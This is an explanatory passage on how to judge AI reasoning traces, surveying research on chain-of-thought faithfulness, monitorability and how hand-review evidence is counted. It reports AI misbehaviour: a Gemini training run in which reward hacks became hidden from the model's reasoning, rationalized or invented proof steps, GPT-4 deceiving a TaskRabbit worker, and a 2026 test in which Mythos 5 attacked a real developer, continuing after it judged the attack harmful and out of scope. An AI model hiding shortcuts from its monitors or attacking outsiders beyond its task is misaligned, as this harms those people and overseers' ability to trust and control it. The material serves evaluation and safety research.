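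Such steps were rare. In traces from the smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in the model's longer "thinking" mode. Many responses to easy problems contained none, often because the model was already likely to reach its answer before it wrote the first step. A rater may therefore look for a key step in a trace that has none. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports the related finding that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends and the remaining steps don't change its probability.

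### Why the two measures can disagree

A logically necessary step can still have an importance of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. The step that works out one part of the expression is logically required, but the model would have worked that part out anyway, so writing the step down doesn't change the probability of the answer.

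The library's trace can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the model has just noted the 21-day loan. If it next writes that two renewals add 42 days, it reaches 3 May in 90% of continuations, and if it writes anything else, in 40%. It writes the renewal sentence 80% of the time. Before that sentence, the probability of reaching 3 May is therefore

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The sentence raises this to 90%, so its importance is 10 points. Compared only with cases where the model writes something else, its importance is 50 points. Du and colleagues prove that the larger figure always equals the smaller one divided by the probability of writing something else, which is 20% here. A useful step therefore looks less important by their main measure when it is more predictable.

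Deletion has a different weakness. The model might never have written the text that remains, and other sentences in it may supply the missing information. Resampling uses only text that the model produced. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a third method, in which researchers slightly alter the numbers in a step and then make the model answer immediately. A claim that a step "mattered" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test that the step passed.

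### Can a model find the important steps?

Du and colleagues tested LLM judges rather than people. They gave each judge the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and one step from it, and asked how much that step had changed the probability of the model's final answer. They then ranked the steps by the judge's scores and measured how well this ranking placed the consequential steps near the top. Because the importance figures are estimates, even a perfect judge could not score 100%, so the researchers calculated the highest score a judge could realistically reach.

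The larger judges did better than a random ranking, but the best one scored only about a ninth of the ceiling on problems from five math benchmarks and a sixth on another benchmark. The researchers then trained models, called critics, on thousands of steps whose importance they had already measured. The table shows the critics' results on new problems from the same five benchmarks.

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
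|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score, from 0 to 1 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Ceiling for that score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the top-ranked 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling for that share | about 61% | 72% |

The critics' most confident choices were about as good as the measurements allowed when the answer was wrong, but were mostly false alarms when it was right. Du and colleagues warn that part of this contrast may be misleading, because the consequential step in a response with a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer. A critic can learn to pick that step without understanding what went wrong before it.

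These results suggest, but don't prove, that the text contains only part of the information about which steps matter, especially in successful traces. The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might find more, although larger critics did little better than small ones on this task. The traces also came from small models solving math problems, and no people took part.

### Planted mistakes and key steps

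People do much better when they look for mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants traces from GPT-5 in six formats. Some traces contained one planted mistake, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. In ordinary step-by-step traces, participants identified the step with the mistake 95.5% of the time. That figure fits 21 of 22 cases, which would give an interval of 78% to 99%.

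The same participants also read other traces and chose the step they thought led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format. The researchers did not measure which step mattered, so they couldn't say who was right. But if each trace had one key step, many participants must have chosen the wrong one, because they agreed so little.

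More structure didn't reliably help participants. In the most popular format overall, the model states a plan and then carries it out, but participants found only 57% of the mistakes planted in these traces. They also raised false alarms on 19% of correct traces in that format, compared with 8% of correct step-by-step traces. Each of these two false-alarm rates is based on roughly 25 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

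The traces in this study averaged about four steps, so a random guess would often have found the mistake. In the experiments in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people had the most trouble noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in the gaps themselves. People who agreed with a model's conclusion also tended to notice fewer errors in its reasoning.

### Long traces, summaries and verified reasoning

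Real traces can be far longer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who each examined a trace containing errors. Many complained that it was long, repetitive and badly organized. Some lost track of which premises led to which conclusions when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. They also read differently. One judged the plan first, another looked for key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are, but the differences suggest that raters should receive instructions on how to read a trace.

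The researchers then built a tool that flags suspect sentences and draws the connections between steps. To test its error detection, they had people label 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences. The tool found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Either could help a rater decide where to look first, but someone would have to check every flag and read some of the unflagged sentences.

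Sixteen other people tried the tool and rated it highly for locating errors. They did not do the same tasks with plain text, so their ratings can't show how much it helped. A smaller experiment in *ReTrace* (2025) compared the raw trace with two visual layouts. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, and 16 and 17 of 18 with the layouts. The questions were easy, which left almost no room for improvement.

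*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text that might accompany the same answers: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning generated by a program. The questions were about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time. The methods section describes four groups of 25 people, each shown one kind of text, but the introduction mentions 125 participants in five groups.

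| | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Verified reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of following every step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Both ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls them medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings is always a whole number, so at least the mental demand figures must be some kind of average. The raw traces still did clearly worse, and their differences from the verified reasoning were statistically significant.

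The participants rated how well they understood the reasoning but did not have to demonstrate this by finding an error or predicting the model's behavior. For the rating called faithfulness, they judged whether the reasoning was free of gaps and fitted the supplied facts. A trace can meet both criteria without describing what produced the answer.

A text that is easier to read can also leave people no better at judging the answer. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers, 42% of the answers that participants accepted after reading a raw trace were wrong, compared with 44% after a summary. Half of all the answers were wrong, so neither text helped much. In hand review, a summary may omit the mistake the rater is looking for. Raters can use a summary to navigate a long trace, but they should assign labels from the original trace.

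### Labels that the text can support

A codebook can safely include arithmetic errors, false premises, contradictions between steps and claims that the cited source doesn't support. The rater should quote the faulty sentence and state what it conflicts with, so that a second rater can repeat the check. It also helps to record whether the trace later corrects the mistake, because otherwise a model that corrects an error will look as bad as one whose final answer depends on it.

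Raters can also label missing steps, but they will probably overlook many. Solving the problem before reading the trace gives them something to compare it with. Raters can also label a sentence as a self-check if the label describes only its wording. The geometry example shows why counting self-checks can't show how many of them helped.

Raters shouldn't use the text alone to decide which step was decisive, which fact the model relied on or which sentences were filler. In the question about the price of glasses, "Okay, let's see" looked like filler, but deleting it changed what came next.

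Answering these questions requires an experiment. Suppose the library's trace allows three renewals instead of two, and the answer is 24 May, which is 84 days after 1 March. The date matches the mistake, so the mistake may have led to the date. To test this, the library can cut the trace off after the sentence about renewals and let the model finish it 50 times, then correct the sentence to two renewals and repeat. If 24 May appears in 45 of the first 50 answers and 5 of the second 50, the sentence clearly affected the date. If it appears about equally often in both sets, the visible mistake probably made little difference.

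The library can run the test only if it can edit a trace and have the model continue from it. Many commercial chatbots show users only a summary or part of the trace. A rater who can't run the test can still record the three renewals as the first visible error and leave open whether that error produced the wrong date.

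## Experiments on whether a trace reports what produced the answer

Reading a trace alone can't show whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reports what produced the answer, because a rater sees only what the model wrote. If the library's chatbot chose a date because of something in the prompt that the trace never mentions, even a careful rater with a good codebook can't discover this from the trace. To test faithfulness, researchers change the question, the trace or the model's internal state, then check whether the answer responds as the trace implies it should.

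### Planting a cue

The hint test adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the trace reports it. Suppose the library has 200 questions about due dates. For each one, it prepares a second version with a remark that a colleague at the desk believes in a particular wrong date. The test then has four steps:

1. Ask each question without the remark and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with the remark.
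3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the colleague's date.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the colleague.

If 60 answers switch and 20 of their traces mention the colleague, the mention rate is 33%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 46%. In the other 40 traces, a rater would find an argument for the wrong date and no mention of where it came from.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 60 answers might have switched even without the remark. The library can estimate how many by asking all 200 questions a second time without it. If 10 answers switch to the colleague's date in that run, the remark caused only about 50 of the 60 switches. The mention rate is then 40%, provided that all 20 mentions were among those 50.

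The codebook also has to define what counts as a mention. A trace might include the colleague's view and a stated plan to work out the date independently, but then reach the colleague's date through a faulty sum. A lenient rater would count this as a mention, while a strict one would not, because the trace presents the sum as the reason for the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They showed that a prompt can bias a model's answers without the bias appearing in its explanations, according to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026). Such omissions depend partly on training. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a later method that trained models to report these influences, cutting undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

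The hint test covers only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. A model may report every planted remark and still leave out a preference it acquired in training. Its traces may also be accurate when nobody has planted a remark, even if it hides the remarks that are planted.

### The same question both ways round

Arcuschin and colleagues avoided planted cues by asking 15 models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers Yes to both or No to both contradicts itself.

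In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered No again. In 200 runs of each question, it answered No 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Neither trace mentions that the order of the names made a difference.

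The researchers collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same;
- on similar questions, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least five percentage points;
- the question it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
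| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a long trace before the answer | 0.04% |

These models are one or two generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates at the bottom of the table are also too low for the test to measure. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their final questions are still ambiguous, which would be roughly 97 pairs. DeepSeek R1 had only about 18 unfaithful pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long trace had two, so ambiguous questions could account for all of them, but not for GPT-4o mini's 650 or so. An earlier version of the study, with a weaker filter for ambiguity, reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

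More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its rate rose slightly. With the lower limit, the model declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once in ten attempts, saying that it lacked information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5%, and the researchers found by reading the traces that the model sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or a No instead.

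### Does a contradiction prove that the trace is unfaithful?

Some of these contradictions may arise because different wordings lead a model to recall different facts. If it recalls 1994 as a film's release year in one run and 1997 in another, and each trace includes the year the model used in that run, the model is unreliable but both traces may be faithful.

Arcuschin and colleagues therefore separated pairs in which the facts changed from pairs in which only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. For the typical model, only the facts changed in 52% of the unfaithful pairs. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. If that 18% applied to GPT-4o mini, about 2.4% of all its pairs would be unfaithful in a way that faulty recall can't explain, compared with 13.5% that were unfaithful overall.

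The researchers think that even the changed facts point to rationalization, because they changed in the direction needed to support the model's lean. They also found signs of the lean in the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning, which makes their interpretation plausible. But they call their evidence preliminary and say they have not established the direction of causation.

They also checked the results by hand. They drew one unfaithful pair at random for each type of question from a subset of the models, for a total of 227 pairs, and report that the label matched their own impression in the "vast majority", without giving the count. An automatic retest is more informative. They collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, and 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

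A reviewer can use the same method with little effort. The library could ask the chatbot whether members may keep a DVD longer than a book, and then whether they may keep a book longer than a DVD. If the chatbot answers Yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, though a rater who saw only one trace might have passed it. Reading the two traces side by side will show whether the chatbot changed its facts or its argument.

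### Work that the trace claims but does not contain

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the correct responses. They then used a language model to search for steps that were clearly illogical, that the final answer depended on and that were not acknowledged as illogical anywhere in the trace. The researchers read every response it flagged.

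One problem is to find the positive integers *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2 that didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger *n*. Its answer, that only *n* = 1 works, is right, but the trace contains no such examination. Claude also made a slip in the *n* = 1 example, where it wrote *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 but calculated with the two values swapped.

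Models that write a long trace before answering took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same three developers, by an average of about 17 percentage points. The shortcuts also tended to recur. When models retried problems on which they had taken a shortcut, 65% of the new responses contained one, compared with 18.8% across all problems.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the step invalid when shown it in a new conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of the error. The result shows that the model can recognize the error when asked, but not that it did so while writing. A rater can label the step as unsupported either way, and needs only a single trace to see the error, whereas finding a contradiction between answers requires comparing two.

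### When the answer settles

Other researchers have tried to find when a model settles on its answer. If it does so early, the rest of the trace can't be an account of how the model reached that answer.

To find when a model became confident in its answer, Scalena and colleagues cut its trace after each sentence, made it answer immediately and recorded its confidence. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. The largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest and came after 43% to 68% of the trace, depending on the benchmark. For Google's gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13% to 23%.

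They then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of competition problems. The table shows how often the answer survived.

| Numbers changed | Before the answer settled | After it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly biased against the later text. The researchers left the early part intact when they corrupted the later part, but when they corrupted the early part they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to detect the corruption. The later text also had some effect, since corrupting half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

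The later text was full of hedging and rechecking, which a rater could easily mistake for care. But the early part often contained real deliberation. In many traces the model was confident of one answer, then dropped it for another. These traces were more than twice as long as those in which it went straight to its final answer.

Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could already solve without a trace. Their results therefore describe cases in which writing a trace helped, while ordinary use probably includes many easier questions whose answers are settled before the trace begins. Their method also forces an answer from a model that might have continued reasoning. They tested only problems with a single checkable answer, and an agent's run may have no single point at which an answer is settled.

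### What a reader of the text alone would miss

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the internal calculations of nine open models instead of interrupting the models. After each step, they applied the logit lens, which turns a model's unfinished calculations into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet.

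The two matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over the models and seven benchmarks. The figure varied with the task, from 91% for one model on a logic test to 4% for another on a planning test. In 58% of the mismatches the detectors found, the internal signal barely moved while the model kept writing.

Several checks suggest that these steps contributed little. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting traces short at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting them at a random step.

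The evidence that models settled on an answer long before they wrote it is weaker. In only 1.4% of the detections did the signal settle on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it, and 85% of the idle steps occurred without such a case. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong one looks undecided.

Li and colleagues then gave the text alone to three LLM judges. The judges agreed well with each other, with an AC1 of 0.78, but they put 82% of the cases in a different category from the internal measurement. They labelled these cases as the model reaching its answer too early, while the detectors had classed them as idle continuation. Part of the judges' agreement comes from using one label for most cases. If the other 18% of labels were spread evenly over the remaining four categories, the same judgments would give a Fleiss' kappa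 of only about 0.37.

Human raters reached an AC1 of 0.71 on the same five categories, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right either. The categories overlap: 68% of the unfaithful steps in one large pool met the definition of more than one, so raters can reasonably choose different labels for the same step. A codebook for human raters should not include labels whose definitions refer to a model's internal state.

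### Traces that the model needs

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes a good argument that traces are more informative than these experiments suggest. A model that can work out the answer internally is free to write anything, but if it has to write down intermediate results in order to use them later, a reader can find them in the trace.

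Comparing accuracy with and without a trace shows whether a model needs the trace to do a task. LaMDA's math score fell by more than half when a row of dots replaced its written reasoning, so the score depended partly on the content of that reasoning. A current model can probably add the library's 21 and 42 days without writing out any steps.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a model a task that was meant to require intermediate steps. The prompt listed facts linking made-up words, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down each word it reached. The researchers also wrote a second version of the prompt in which one link led to a different word. They copied the model's internal activations for that different word into the original run, at the place where the model had written the step, and let it continue.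 The visible text stayed the same. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to the one that follows from the substituted word.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of 851 attempts. Copying the same activations to a random place did this only 11.3% of the time. Even changing the fact in the prompt itself worked in just 83% of cases, so the written steps came close to the most that the method could detect. (The paper puts this at about 96% of the maximum, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%.)

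An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its written steps much less often. The rate at which it used them fell from 68% on chains of two links to 30% on chains of six, while Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The study counted only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which excluded more than half of Qwen3-1.7B's runs. A trace may therefore be least reliable as a record when a task is near the limit of what a model can do, though two models from one family are weak evidence for this.

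The researchers also tried the more usual method of editing the word in the text. This changed the answer to the predicted one 88.2% of the time, and on matched cases it did so 11.4 percentage points more often than copying activations. But the model processes the edited word when it continues, so it may follow the new text even if it had not relied on the old. The library's experiment with two and three renewals has the same problem and could overstate how much the original sentence mattered. Copying activations could understate the original text's influence, because it changes one layer at one place and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

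These results show that an answer can depend on the written steps, but the task was a simple lookup and the prompt told the model to state every step. The argument from necessity is also incomplete, because a model may need to write out a calculation and still omit a colleague's remark that settled a close decision. The text would then contain everything needed to compute the answer but not why the model preferred it.

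By contrast, Li and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the text and the internal signal tended to match least on the tasks where written reasoning raised accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42). The relationship depends heavily on the planning test and is not significant when calculated from ranks. Also, a trace that doesn't match the model's commitment can still contain the work that led to it.

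Arcuschin and colleagues cite another objection. The writer nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that critics overstate what unfaithful traces mean for safety, because other ways of explaining a model's behavior also have problems with faithfulness and provide less detail. That is a fair reason to keep reading traces, but it doesn't make any particular trace more reliable.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from many organizations, recommends monitoring traces for signs of intended misbehavior alongside other safety methods. It also warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could make traces less useful.

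Fewer tasks also now require written steps. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A reviewer who relies on the argument from necessity therefore has to repeat the comparison with and without a trace for each new model.

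### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also change what appears in a trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

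A reviewer who judged progress by counting admissions would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, but openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking terms fell by far more, 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but used fewer of the telltale words. In that case, a keyword search would have exaggerated the improvement more than a person reading the same traces would.

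In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the earlier fall. Both conclusions rest on very few runs, and the run that penalized the reasoning was small and not part of any released product. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

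The reviewer's best protection is to label the solution separately from the trace, preferably before reading the trace. For a coding task, one rater could check whether the program does the job or merely satisfies the tests, and another could check whether the trace mentions a shortcut. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the share of shortcut solutions whose traces don't mention the shortcut, which a reviewer can't calculate from the traces alone.

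### Flagging bad answers and certifying good ones

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. Whether this holds depends on how often traces contain visible flaws when the answer is wrong, and how often they do when it is right.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and raters find a flaw in the traces for 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

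| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Trace with a flaw | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Trace without a flaw | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Finding a flaw in a trace triples the probability that the answer is wrong, while finding none only halves it, which fits the conclusion. But if raters found flaws in the traces of 95% of wrong answers, only 1.4% of answers with clean traces would be wrong, and a clean trace would be strong evidence that the answer is right.

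Raters seldom seem to get near 95%. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who had read the raw trace still accepted many wrong answers. The reversed questions suggest that better readers would not entirely solve the problem, because some of the contradictory answers came with arguments that look sound unless the reader also sees the paired question and its answer.

The conclusion does not apply to arguments that a reader can check completely. A valid proof establishes its result even if the model guessed the result first and found the proof afterwards. The same is true of a sum the rater can redo or a quotation the rater can compare with its source. In these cases the rater can use the trace to verify the answer even if the trace is unfaithful, because the check depends on the argument and not on how the model reached the answer. The rater still cannot use the trace to predict how the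 model will behave on the next question.

A flagged flaw in a trace does not show that the answer is wrong. Every Putnam answer with a flagged shortcut was correct, because the researchers had discarded the wrong answers. Discounting those answers would have meant rejecting correct results, although a mathematician would be right to reject them as proofs. In Scalena and colleagues' experiment, changing a fifth of the numbers in the later text left 95% of the answers the same, so an arithmetic error near the end of a long trace may be real but have no effect on the answer. The rater should record where the flaw occurs and check the answer independently before calling it wrong.

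The conclusion is strongest when the question is what the model did, such as whether it took a shortcut or followed a planted remark. An admission is usually worth acting on, because a reader can look for the shortcut it describes. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence. By the end of Google's training run, someone who accepted every trace without an admission would have missed more than a third of the hacks.

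## What a single striking example supports, and how to word the claim

Readers often remember one example from a hand review and forget the counts. A genuine example proves that a behavior can occur under the conditions of that example. The invented promise of a reminder, for instance, proves that the library's chatbot can make up a service. It doesn't show how often the chatbot does so, what causes it, or whether a newer version is better.

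A single example is weak evidence of how often a model does something, because someone chose it, usually from many attempts. If a behavior occurs in one run in 1,000, a person who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A screenshot of that run would look the same as one from a model that behaves that way every time.

Claims about causes and trends need a comparison. Suppose the promise appeared the day after the library reworded its instructions to the chatbot. The new wording is the cause only if the old wording produces fewer such promises, which the library can't know without testing both. Likewise, an example from a new model is evidence of change only if someone has searched the old model's answers equally hard.

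Readers also assume motives. If the trace had contained the sentence "she would probably like a reminder", a reader might conclude that the chatbot was trying to please the member, when it might just as well have reproduced a line that appears on many library websites. A reader who thinks of only one explanation will be more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

### The "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers trained it by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Partway through training, the model stopped while solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. The researchers presented this as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by reconsidering its first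 approach.

The trace shows that a partly trained model could write such a passage. The printed excerpt stops before the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the new attempt succeeded. Showing that the training produced the behavior also requires examining the model as it was before training.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), another group gave math problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases. The training that followed therefore didn't create these phrases, though it may have made them more common. In a later version of their paper, in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait" and "mistake" and found that they increased severalfold during training. That is much better evidence of a trend than one trace, but the traces also grew much longer, so a rate per 1,000 words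 would be more informative than a raw count.

The second group also tested whether the phrases went with better answers by comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to the same question with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still help, because a model may be more likely to reflect after making a mistake, just as people who visit a doctor are sicker on average than people who don't. Measuring the benefit requires resampling from just before and just after the remark, as Du and colleagues did.

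### Talking apes and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes. They define scheming as a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The most famous anecdote from that time is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to express something new, but she may just have named the water and then the bird. They would have needed a record of all her combinations, including the meaningless ones, to tell which she had done. The psychologist Herbert Terrace made such a record for another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting the right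 signs. One of Nim's sequences was 16 signs long but only repeated a request for an orange.

A well-known story about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. In a safety test, the model reportedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which couldn't browse. The story supports the claim that GPT-4 could write a deceptive message in that setting, but not that it thought of the plan and carried it out alone.

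They have three further criticisms:

- Many studies lack a proper control. In one, models underperformed on a test after researchers told them to, which ordinary obedience would explain.
- Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming. A model with conflicting instructions about finishing its work and shutting down may waver between them, which sounds sinister. If the conflict were between two desserts to recommend, nobody would worry.
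- The language often goes beyond the results. Some researchers wrote that models "know" when someone is testing them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. By that logic, a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs knows whether its own computer is indoors.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they praise some of the studies. One objection they anticipate is that a single anecdote is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repetition can show which. That is right if the question is what the player tends to do, but some decisions depend only on whether something can happen. A testing body that has seen one agent attack an outsider should restrict internet access before it knows how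 often this happens.

Another objection is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how researchers assess the evidence for it. This is a good rule for forming beliefs, but it doesn't settle what action to take, because a government can reasonably take precautions against something it considers unlikely. They concede that apes are a poor comparison in one respect, because AI capabilities grow quickly. They also concede that publishing early is sometimes worth a loss of rigor.

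Much of the criticized evidence came from invented scenarios that pushed models towards bad behavior. In several incidents in 2026, models attacked real outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack, so the criticism no longer applies to all the evidence. It is still unclear how often models behave this way, what causes it and what motive, if any, they have.

### One incident, several counts

In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests with internet access switched on. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI knows of no resulting harm.

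The published counts look inconsistent at first. UK AISI's incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* gives 10 runs out of 122. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

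These figures are consistent if some runs contained several instances. Dividing 19 instances by 122 runs gives 16%, but only 8% of the runs were affected (95% interval 5% to 14%). For Mythos 5 alone the share is 21% (11% to 35%), so only one of the other 79 runs was affected. None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. The tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, and UK AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

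A denominator can also be too large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth among transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A rate of four in 481 million could understate the risk, because most of those runs may never have given the model a chance to attack anyone. All four incidents occurred in tests that told Claude it had no internet access when it did. The number of such runs would be a much better denominator.

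The large search also found the four known cases again, which is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure its sensitivity precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all serious cases, finding all four would give an interval of 51% to 100% for the share of serious cases the search detects.

### Replaying the incident

UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that let researchers count behaviour seen in the Mythos 5 incident. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from the middle of the attack, edited it and let the model continue. A simulator produced all the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

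They ran each model 25 times at each number of clarifications, from 0 to 16 in steps of two, for 225 runs per model. Each clarification suggested or stated that the developer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet was real. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack.

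| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Runs that continued the attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 87–100% |
| 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 4–30% |

Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 5 in 100 billion for this difference. Because the researchers changed only that section, the result is strong evidence that the instruction stopped most of the attacks. It also shows that some attacks weren't stopped, and the original transcript alone could not have shown either finding.

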